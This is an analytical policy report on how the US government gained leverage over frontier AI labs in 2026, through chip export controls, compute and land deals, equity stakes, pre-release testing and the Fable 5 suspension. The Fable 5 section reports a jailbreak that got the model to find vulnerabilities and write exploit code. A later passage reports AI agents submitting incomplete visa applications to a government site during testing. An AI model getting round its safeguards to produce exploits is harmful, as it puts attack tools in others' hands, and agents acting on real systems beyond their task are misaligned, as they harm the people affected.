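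BIS changed the rules for such projects on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements for several countries and for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the provision on the Emirates, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) the reporting duty. In December 2026, the position for advanced chips was roughly this:

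| Where the chips go | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| China | Yes. BIS reviews the H200 and similar chips case by case, and presumes denial for more powerful ones |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Exempt deals need monthly reports |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless the deal involves only companies the US government has already approved |
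| A data centre anywhere that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country | Yes |

The threshold in the last row equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Suppose Northlight needs 5,000 chips in Malaysia. If it builds its own data centre there, it can use the American exemption. If it rents from a Singaporean company that still has to import the chips, that company needs a licence, and Northlight has to wait for the decision. If the company later rents 1,000 H200s in the same building to a Chinese firm, it would need permission for that use even though the chips are already installed, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. If the company breaks the rules and BIS cuts off its supply, Northlight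 may have to find another site.

The new rule also shows how much discretion BIS claims in interpreting its old ones. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside export controls, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had even lobbied Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Congress hasn't enacted the bill, but BIS now maintains that selling computing power to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A data-centre operator that followed the earlier advice could therefore face penalties. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so the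 agency may not have made this change willingly.

### Model weights and foreign staff

The Biden administration tried to control models as well as chips. Its AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the control list. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than about 10^26 operations. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS formally removed most of it, including 4E091.

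At the end of 2026, no entry on the list specifically covers model weights. BIS could add one or send a lab a letter. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the easiest part of an AI system to bring under export control, because they are the technology itself and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

A control on weights would also affect a lab that never sends them abroad. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Releases to American citizens and permanent residents are exempt.

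Suppose 80 of Northlight's 200 foreign researchers and engineers are permanent residents. If BIS put the weights of the lab's best model back under export control, the other 120 would need licences to work with those weights directly, and BIS could treat a Canadian and a Chinese researcher very differently. Unlike today's clearance rules, this control would cover the lab's main commercial product. Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. BIS's control list still covers technology for advanced chips, which matters to labs that design their own.

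### Whether using a model is an export

Most of a lab's foreign customers use its models over the internet and never receive the weights. BIS restricted this kind of use in June 2026 with a letter barring foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it temporarily suspended the model, and Americans lost access too.

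Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the law probably doesn't allow this. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology isn't a release. The regulations also leave out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government's best reply is probably that people can distill a model by training a rival on its answers to a huge number of questions. But distillation is laborious, as is reconstructing source code, so the exclusion of object code weakens that reply.

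Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answer might be an export if it helped someone build a controlled cyber weapon, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. That would support a ban on particular answers. To justify banning the whole model, officials would have to show that its safeguards couldn't reliably prevent such answers.

The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, which is an odd basis for a ban that covers every foreigner. The government may well lose if a court ever rules on the question. But Anthropic complied within hours, and a lab can lose many customers before a judge considers the case.

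### How far the controls reach

Export controls give the government strong power over chip makers, whose foreign customers need the physical product, and over a lab's expansion abroad. They give it much less power over a lab that trains its models in American data centres and sells them to American customers. BIS can't use an ordinary export licence to approve that lab's training runs, choose its domestic customers or take part of its domestic revenue. The staff and internet-access theories would extend the controls to the lab's domestic business, but the government has removed the list entry that would best support the staff theory, and courts may reject the internet-access theory.

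The Cairo Review argues that each new use of export control powers makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to foreign customers who fear that Washington could cut them off. If a control drove those customers away, the lab would have less foreign business for the government to use as leverage.

Companies have also influenced the rules. The government dropped the diffusion rule partly because industry objected, and the H200 policy followed months of lobbying by Huang, who argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors. It isn't obvious who was controlling whom in the H200 case, since the government got a payment and some conditions, while Nvidia got access to a market that officials had closed on national security grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* records that former officials were uneasy about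 trading security decisions for revenue.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* links the H200 approval to Huang's strong personal relationship with Trump, but Trump never let Nvidia sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China. Huang lost his job in November 2026, days before BIS tightened the rules and Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped the shipments to China. The company has since set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia and every lab and cloud company can next formally try to change the November rule during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

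## Public compute, power and shareholdings

A government can also gain influence over a lab by supplying something the lab needs, such as computing power, a building site, electricity or capital, and attaching conditions. The more easily the lab could get the same thing elsewhere, the less influence the government gains. The leading American labs mostly buy their computing power from private companies, and in 2026 they were giving some of it to the government.

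### The Genesis Mission

The main federal programme for AI computing is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created in November 2025 to speed up scientific research. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), directs the Energy Secretary to build a platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services and federal scientific data. The Secretary runs the platform and sets its priorities, and agencies use it to work on an official list of scientific challenges. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, but it doesn't merge the private AI labs or put them under government command.

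A company can normally apply for time on a national laboratory's supercomputer. It usually pays nothing if it publishes the results, but it pays the full cost if it keeps them private. It can also sign a cooperative research agreement, under which the laboratory contributes staff, equipment and computer time, but no money. The government then gets a free licence to use any resulting invention. Similarly, the research teams that Genesis funds typically own what they invent, while the government gets the right to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

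The data may be more valuable to a frontier lab than the computers. The order describes the government's scientific datasets as the largest collection in the world, and a lab can't buy most of the unpublished ones anywhere else. To use them, the lab has to let officials vet its staff and follow federal rules on cybersecurity, secrecy and exports. Officials therefore gain some say over who works on a joint project. But the lab can decline the project and keep training its commercial models without the data.

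The labs have joined on fairly loose terms. By December 2025, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, had signed memorandums of understanding, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. OpenAI, which had already installed its models at some national laboratories, describes its memorandum as a way to "explore opportunities" for more joint work. Anthropic offered Claude and a team of engineers to build tools for the laboratories' scientists (EnergyNow, 2025). These arrangements give the Energy Department no say over what either company trains or releases.

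Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that 11 of the companies offered more in October 2026, pledging $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. These figures probably overstate what the companies are giving up, because a credit costs the supplier less than its list price. Nvidia has also spread its $1 billion over five years. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, points out that in return Nvidia gets a generation of scientists who learn to work with its chips and software.

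The government needs the help. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop that money was limiting it (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). About 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, but both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow the department about $468 million for Genesis work in fiscal year 2027.

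### Who depends on whom for compute

The Energy Department also relies on companies to build its new supercomputers. In October 2025 it announced two AMD machines, Lux and Discovery, for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. An official told Reuters that the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing power, according to IEEE ComSoc's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion AI supercomputer partnership with AMD*. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists those companies as AMD, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oracle. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* gives 2026 as the date for Lux and 2028 for Discovery.

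The Department of Energy plans a larger machine, Solstice, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and will be the biggest AI supercomputer at any of the department's laboratories, according to *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). Private industry will help pay for this one too, and DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* says it will serve industry's projects as well as the government's.

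Solstice will be very large for a public machine, but it would not stand out at a frontier lab. In 2024, xAI was running about 100,000 older Nvidia chips in Memphis. Power consumption is a rough way to compare different kinds of chip. A Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so Solstice's 100,000 would draw around 200 megawatts. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that a single deal with Google would bring it well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026, more than five times as much.

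The Energy Department can't put much pressure on a frontier lab by threatening to withhold public compute. If the government wanted to train its own frontier model, it would probably have to rent computing power from the same cloud companies that the labs use, or take it with rated orders under the Defense Production Act. The department has more influence over universities and start-ups, which often can't afford private clusters and may have to accept its terms.

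### Land and electricity

Land and power are harder for a lab to replace, because a large data centre can't open until it has a site, permits and a grid connection. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah site in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In such projects the company usually leases the land, pays for the data centre, owns the machines and decides what they run. It owes rent and whatever else the lease requires.

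A lab can compare a government site with private ones before it signs a lease, but it can't move the building once it has spent $10 billion on it. If the lease lets officials inspect the site, approve new tenants or refuse a renewal, they have lasting leverage over the lab's computing power, even though the lab owns every chip. A lease that only sets the rent and the safety rules gives them much less leverage.

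The president has little direct control over grid connections. Utilities and regional grid operators normally handle them, and an independent agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, regulates transmission between states. When Energy Secretary Chris Wright wanted faster connections for very large users in October 2025, he had to propose new rules to the commission and let it decide. Even if a president persuaded the commission to help data centres in general, he would struggle to move one favoured lab to the front of the queue, because federal law forbids undue preference between customers.

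The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives Trump more room to act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* notes that a March 2026 order let the Energy Department use the Act's priority powers directly for energy needs. The department could, for example, make a manufacturer fill an American customer's order for transformers before a foreign one. The Federation also said that most of the money for Trump's April energy determinations had not materialized, since Congress would have to provide it.

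A power plant with DPA financing still belongs to the energy company, which runs it with the grid operator. The lab only buys power from it. But if the financing came with conditions about whom the plant serves, a lab that had planned its next data centre around the plant would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials.

### The Intel stake

The government has gone much further with shareholdings, though not yet in the labs. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses a Cato Institute count that includes chip makers, mining companies and nuclear firms. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals for shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) and cites an estimated total cost of about $30 billion.

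The most important deal for AI is with Intel, the largest American maker of processors. In August 2025 Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later, by Trump's account, he suggested to Tan that Intel give the government 10 percent of the company, and Tan agreed. The government got 9.9 percent for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants that Intel had won, but not yet received, under a 2022 law to support chip making.

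Intel described the government's stake as passive when it announced the deal. The government gets no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions. It also got a warrant for another 5 percent, which it can use only if Intel stops owning a majority of its chip-manufacturing business. The warrant gives Intel a reason not to sell that business, but the shares give officials less say than an ordinary investor with 10 percent would have.

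The stake has been a very good investment. Its market value peaked at $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion, according to *Mint*. Trump told *Fortune* that he should have asked for more.

The formal terms may understate the government's influence. The president had just demanded Tan's resignation, then dropped the demand when Intel handed over shares. So Tan may well listen if the same president calls about a factory, even though the contract doesn't require him to respond.

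### Limits in the Defense Production Act bill

Congress didn't vote on the Intel deal, and the legal basis for several of the others is uncertain. In July 2025 the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company. The purchase put the Pentagon in line to become the company's largest shareholder. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act lets the president provide financial incentives but doesn't explicitly mention shares.

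H.R. 7688, the bill to renew and amend the Act, would accept such purchases but restrict them:

- The government could not use the Act to buy shares if it would then hold 15 percent or more of the company.
- The official in charge of the DPA's fund would first have to report to Congress that the company couldn't raise the money privately on commercially reasonable terms.
- Congress would get the documents within ten days, and an annual report on what each holding was worth and what it was for.
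- The government would have to sell as soon as this was commercially feasible.
- Companies in which the president, the vice president or their close relatives hold at least 20 percent of any class of shares could not receive the Act's financial incentives.

The private funding test would exclude the leading labs for now. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November, nobody could plausibly report that the company can't find private capital. The test might allow the government to invest after a crash, when a lab would also be in a weak position to refuse conditions.

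The other limits would constrain the government less. They apply only to the DPA, so they wouldn't have stopped the Intel deal, which used money from a different law, and they probably wouldn't cover shares that a lab gave away. The 15 percent cap also wouldn't stop the government from taking a single share that carries a veto.

### Proposals for stakes in the labs

In early June 2026 the news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about shares. The talks included Sam Altman, according to a Reuters column by Mike Dolan. The idea was for companies to cede shares voluntarily, with the returns going to public purposes or perhaps to households as dividends. Trump told reporters the next day that it would be almost "a partnership with the American public" and that he would look into it.

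Reports differ on how many labs were interested. The R Street Institute mentions accounts of talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) says that Anthropic was not taking part in the plan. In July, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) described a more specific version, in which Altman had reportedly discussed a 5 percent stake in OpenAI and suggested that the other leading labs put a similar share into a government-run fund.

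In the *New York Times*, Bernie Sanders defended his plan for a public fund to own half of each large AI company. He argued that the companies built their models on books, music, code and conversations produced by people everywhere, so the public should share in the profits and help decide how the technology develops. If Congress took the shares from unwilling investors, it would formally nationalize half of each company. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholder votes, but it would need at least one other vote to pass anything.

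By December 2026 no leading lab had publicly agreed to give or sell the government shares. In late November Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still described the 5 percent stake in OpenAI as something Altman had discussed proposing. The labs' agreements with the Energy Department covered models, staff time and computing credits.

### What different shares would let the government decide

Suppose Northlight, the imaginary lab, is about to pay its shareholders a dividend of $1 billion, and the government holds one of three kinds of stake. In the voting case, the founders and the other investors hold 45 percent each, leaving the government with 10 percent. In the veto case, the government's share lets it block a sale of the company or the release of any new frontier model.

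| Decision | 5 percent without votes | 10 percent with votes | One share with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board | No say | Decides when founders and investors disagree | No say |
| Whether to sell Northlight | No say | Decides when founders and investors disagree | Can block a sale, but can't force one |
| What Northlight trains | No say | No direct say | No direct say |
| When it releases a model | No say | No direct say | Can block a release, but can't order one |
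| Share of the dividend | $50 million | $100 million | Almost nothing |

The 10 percent stake is powerful only because nobody else has a majority. If the founders held 51 percent, the government would lose every vote in which they opposed it. If the government had promised to vote with the board, as it did at Intel, it would have little more say than with the 5 percent stake. Shareholders don't normally vote on training runs or releases. To influence those, the government would have to help elect directors who shared its views and wait for them to persuade or replace the managers.

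The veto works immediately, and the government can use it to bargain. An official can offer to approve a release if Northlight first removes a feature or supplies an agency on better terms.

When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the U.S. government received a golden share, which lets it veto some corporate decisions. The R Street Institute reports that the administration used the share to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Nippon Steel accepted the share because it needed the president's approval for the purchase. An AI lab would have less reason to accept one unless it also needed something only the government could grant, such as a federal site or permission for a foreign investment.

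### For and against a public stake

The main argument for public shareholdings is that they would pay the public if AI made a few investors extremely rich while other people lost their jobs. Kalash adds that shareholdings could also help the companies, which much of the public distrusts, because giving up a small slice of equity may cost them less than harsh regulation or a break-up. He wants a separate public fund to hold the shares, rather than a ministry that regulates AI companies or buys from them. He thinks the companies should still face the same antitrust, liability and safety rules, with no promise of a rescue if they fail.

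He also thinks the government should ask for more than shares when it supplies compute, energy or contracts. It could require cheap computing credits for universities, safety testing, or a commitment to keep public services running if the lab goes bankrupt. These conditions seem more useful than a dividend to a government worried about safety, and they don't require ownership.

Adam Thierer, in his essay for the R Street Institute, opposes government stakes in AI companies, whether large or small. He expects that officials with a stake would choose which firms deserve support and which uses are acceptable, and that companies would then compete for political favour. He worries most about speech, because officials who can save a steel plant through a special share might use similar influence to change what a chatbot tells the public about them. He prefers broad taxes and general rules.

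Thierer's argument is convincing for a golden share but weaker for the passive stake Kalash describes, which would give officials no formal way to change a model's answers. Officials can also put pressure on a company without owning any of it. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, less than two weeks after removing him, reportedly under intense lobbying from the White House. The government owned no Nvidia shares through any such deal, although Trump said the next day that it was "probably not too late" to get some.

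Even passive shares can give the government a conflict of interest. It already regulates companies and buys from them, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that when it also owns part of them, it becomes a referee with a stake in one of the teams. Suppose the government held 5 percent of OpenAI and nothing in Anthropic. If the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic moved enough business to raise OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the government would gain $5 billion. Even if officials had good reasons for the exclusion, Anthropic's lawyers could ask whether the shareholding had influenced it.

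Altman's suggestion that every leading lab contribute the same share would reduce this problem, but the government would still have a reason to protect the existing labs from newcomers and from safety rules that might lower their value. A general tax on profits creates a weaker conflict of interest, because the government collects from every company that succeeds. But the tax raises little from a lab that is growing quickly without making a profit, whereas a shareholder gains as soon as the share price rises.

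Kalash's separate fund would help only if its managers could refuse the president. That would require a law protecting them from dismissal and limiting what they can ask of a company. The Trump administration has so far built its portfolio without such a law, and several agencies make the deals. Some Democrats in Congress have asked for documents on the mining investments, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the shareholdings when they take control in January 2027.

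## Testing before release, voluntary commitments and federal oversight

Testing AI models has brought the federal government closer to having a say over when labs release them, a power that shareholders normally lack. Leading American labs have let officials examine models before release since 2024, although no federal statute requires it. The arrangement was still formally voluntary in 2026, but by then a lab had reason to worry about the consequences of refusing an official request.

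### What CAISI tests, and what follows a bad result

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does most of this testing. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes roughly this process:

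1. The lab gives CAISI a model before the public gets it. It often supplies a version with few or no safeguards, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who had got around them.
2. CAISI looks for capabilities that matter to national security. Evaluators from other agencies may take part.
3. Officials give the lab feedback, and the lab can improve the product. NIST calls these improvements voluntary.
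4. The lab decides whether to release the model. The agreements, as NIST describes them, give CAISI no power to stop it.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. NIST gave no example of a bad result that delayed a launch. The closest known case is GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it in late June only to a small set of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It isn't clear whether a CAISI test prompted the request.

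Trump's executive order of 2 June added a second layer of review. The Next Web reports that in May he had rejected a draft that proposed a mandatory 90-day review, because he feared it would reduce America's advantage. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the final order has the National Security Agency (NSA) develop classified tests of cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A lab can submit such a model for the 30-day review and can also give selected operators of critical infrastructure early access, so that they can fix their own weaknesses first.

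The order explicitly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still considered the classified benchmarks and the review window significant institutional machinery. According to another legal analysis, on Mondaq, participation might become nearly mandatory in practice, because a lab that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. CBS News later reported that the testing framework remained hidden from the public.

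### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

The export control letter that took Fable 5 offline came ten days after Trump signed the order. It also covered a second new Anthropic model, Mythos 5.

- **9 June.** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for cyber defence. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the US government was among those who had red-teamed Fable 5's safeguards before launch.
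- **By 12 June.** Officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.
- **12 June.** Officials urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information but didn't commit to pulling it, according to a press report relayed by The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him he was making a "bad decision". The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.
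- **26 June.** Commerce let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June.** Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Lutnick's "is informed" letter relied on the regulation on military intelligence and on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the 2018 export control law. According to Harvard Law Review, that section lets an agency put temporary controls on new technologies that national security depends on. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

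Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned both the procedure and the legal theory in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked Lutnick whether he had gone through the interagency and public notice process in the same section of the law, whether models with similar capabilities remained on sale, and who would decide when to restore access. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left a court little to decide.

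The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. The administration accused Anthropic of recklessness. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. In an open letter, more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated.

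Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that were in place when Commerce restricted the model, so a lab can't count on a good test result to protect it from another part of the Commerce Department.

### How the promises became conditions

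To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. In more than 99 percent of cases, it blocks the technique Amazon reported, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government caused Anthropic to change a product already on sale, although it didn't write the classifier.

Anthropic also made promises about future models. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists the three in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic published a more detailed version that gives officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for their own research. Anthropic was already doing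 some of this work.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane adds that the specific terms of the commitments are still undisclosed. Anthropic can still call its cooperation voluntary, but it now risks losing its best product if officials decide it hasn't cooperated enough.

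Other labs could learn from this without receiving a letter themselves. Suppose Northlight, the imaginary lab, is ready to launch a model when officials ask it to wait 30 days. Waiting would cost it $100 million in sales. If it refuses, officials may force the model offline, as they did with Fable 5. Northlight expects that would cost it $600 million, mostly because customers would move to rivals permanently. On those figures, Northlight should wait if it thinks the chance of such an order is greater than one in six.

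OpenAI may have reasoned like this when it limited GPT-5.6, though it may simply have shared the government's concerns.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company committed to four layers of control:

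1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
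4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies will also meet to agree on standards and best practices. The accord alone wouldn't give those meetings the antitrust protection that a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act provides.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the commitments include no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A lab can choose its own auditor and decide what to do about a bad report.

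The accord gives officials a public standard to hold the labs to, though it transfers no control right to the government. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Even without such laws, the promises could have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. If a lab told customers that an independent auditor checked its controls when none did, the FTC could treat that as deception.

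The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others. An investigation can burden a lab even if it never ends in a penalty, because the FTC can demand documents and testimony.

### Clayton's task force and the Justice Department

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Hindustan Times reports that the force's three vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence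 director Jay Clayton* (2026).

With these members, officials responsible for defence contracts and those responsible for consumer investigations can discuss the same lab in one meeting. This helps them coordinate, but it could also make a lab more reluctant to refuse any one of them.

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. If the period began on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The charter reportedly also proposes examining whether labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

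Clayton went further in a television interview on 17 October, saying Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk (2026) reports that he used a recent Anthropic incident to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting. The company's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He didn't mention any legal order. The episode is weak evidence of control, because a responsible company would probably have done these things anyway, but it shows that officials already give such instructions.

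Some Democrats thought the Force was too weak. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections.

The Justice Department launched its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) names its leaders as Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, who report to Attorney General Todd Blanche. The task force targets foreign states, international criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. Under that description, the labs are more likely to be victims than suspects, although a lab that lied to customers or investors about safety might count as a company engaged in fraud. For now, the task force seems to put less pressure on the labs than the FTC does.

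### Four steps from promise to obligation

A voluntary promise can become an obligation through the following steps, though they don't have to happen in this order.

| Step | What changes for a lab | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitment | Officials can compare its conduct with its promises | Taken: the CAISI agreements, Anthropic's June commitments and the accord |
| Reporting channel | Officials learn about tests and incidents from the lab itself | Partly taken: CAISI receives models, and Anthropic has promised to report jailbreaks and misuse. The Force is considering a duty for all labs |
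| Consequences for refusal | It may lose contracts or customers, or face an investigation | Taken against Anthropic: the export controls, and the supply chain designation in a separate dispute. The FTC has also opened an inquiry |
| Federal statute | Refusal becomes illegal | Not taken |

Anthropic faced consequences before the labs made their widest public commitment. It lost its best model for 18 days in June, and the six companies signed the accord in September. They may have signed partly to stay on good terms with Trump, but signing also committed them to little that was new, since labs already ran their own evaluations and published safety assessments.

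### Ordinary safety regulation or informal control

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April add up to a licensing regime, although no single step creates one. A defender of the administration could answer that officials were dealing with a safety problem and left the lab in charge of its business.

Officials had a specific report of a jailbreak, and they asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to. They lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic blocked the reported technique. The published commitments don't give the government shares in Anthropic or a say over what it trains. The need to act quickly is also a good reason to give officials some discretion. If a jailbreak really gave the public access to a powerful hacking tool, the government could hardly spend months consulting on a rule.

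A drug company, however, can read the approval criteria before it applies and gets reasons if the agency says no, while Anthropic got neither criteria nor reasons. Gizmodo notes that Lutnick's letter didn't mention cybersecurity, and the commitments that ended the dispute apply to only one company. If Anthropic's tests are right, Commerce also left other models on the market that could do the same thing.

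Comparing how the government treats similar labs would help to separate the two readings. Anthropic had been in open conflict with the administration since February, so officials may have treated it more harshly than they would a friendlier company. But OpenAI, which was on better terms with the government, also limited a release at the government's request. That suggests officials were worried about the models and not only about Anthropic, although they gave Anthropic an order rather than a request.

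Informal control seems the better description of how release was decided in June. Officials stopped an Anthropic product, had the company change it and set conditions for its return, without a standard the company could have checked beforehand. But they have rarely used this power, and there is no public evidence that they have used it to choose what a lab trains. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make the system more like ordinary regulation. It would be much harder to defend as safety policy if officials began to delay releases over matters unrelated to danger, such as a chatbot's political answers or the price an agency pays.

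### What the new Congress could change

Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate the technology companies' dealings with the administration. Their committees could also subpoena the undisclosed terms of Anthropic's June commitments and press Lutnick on the questions he received that month. A written rule might then seem safer to a lab than a private understanding with officials.

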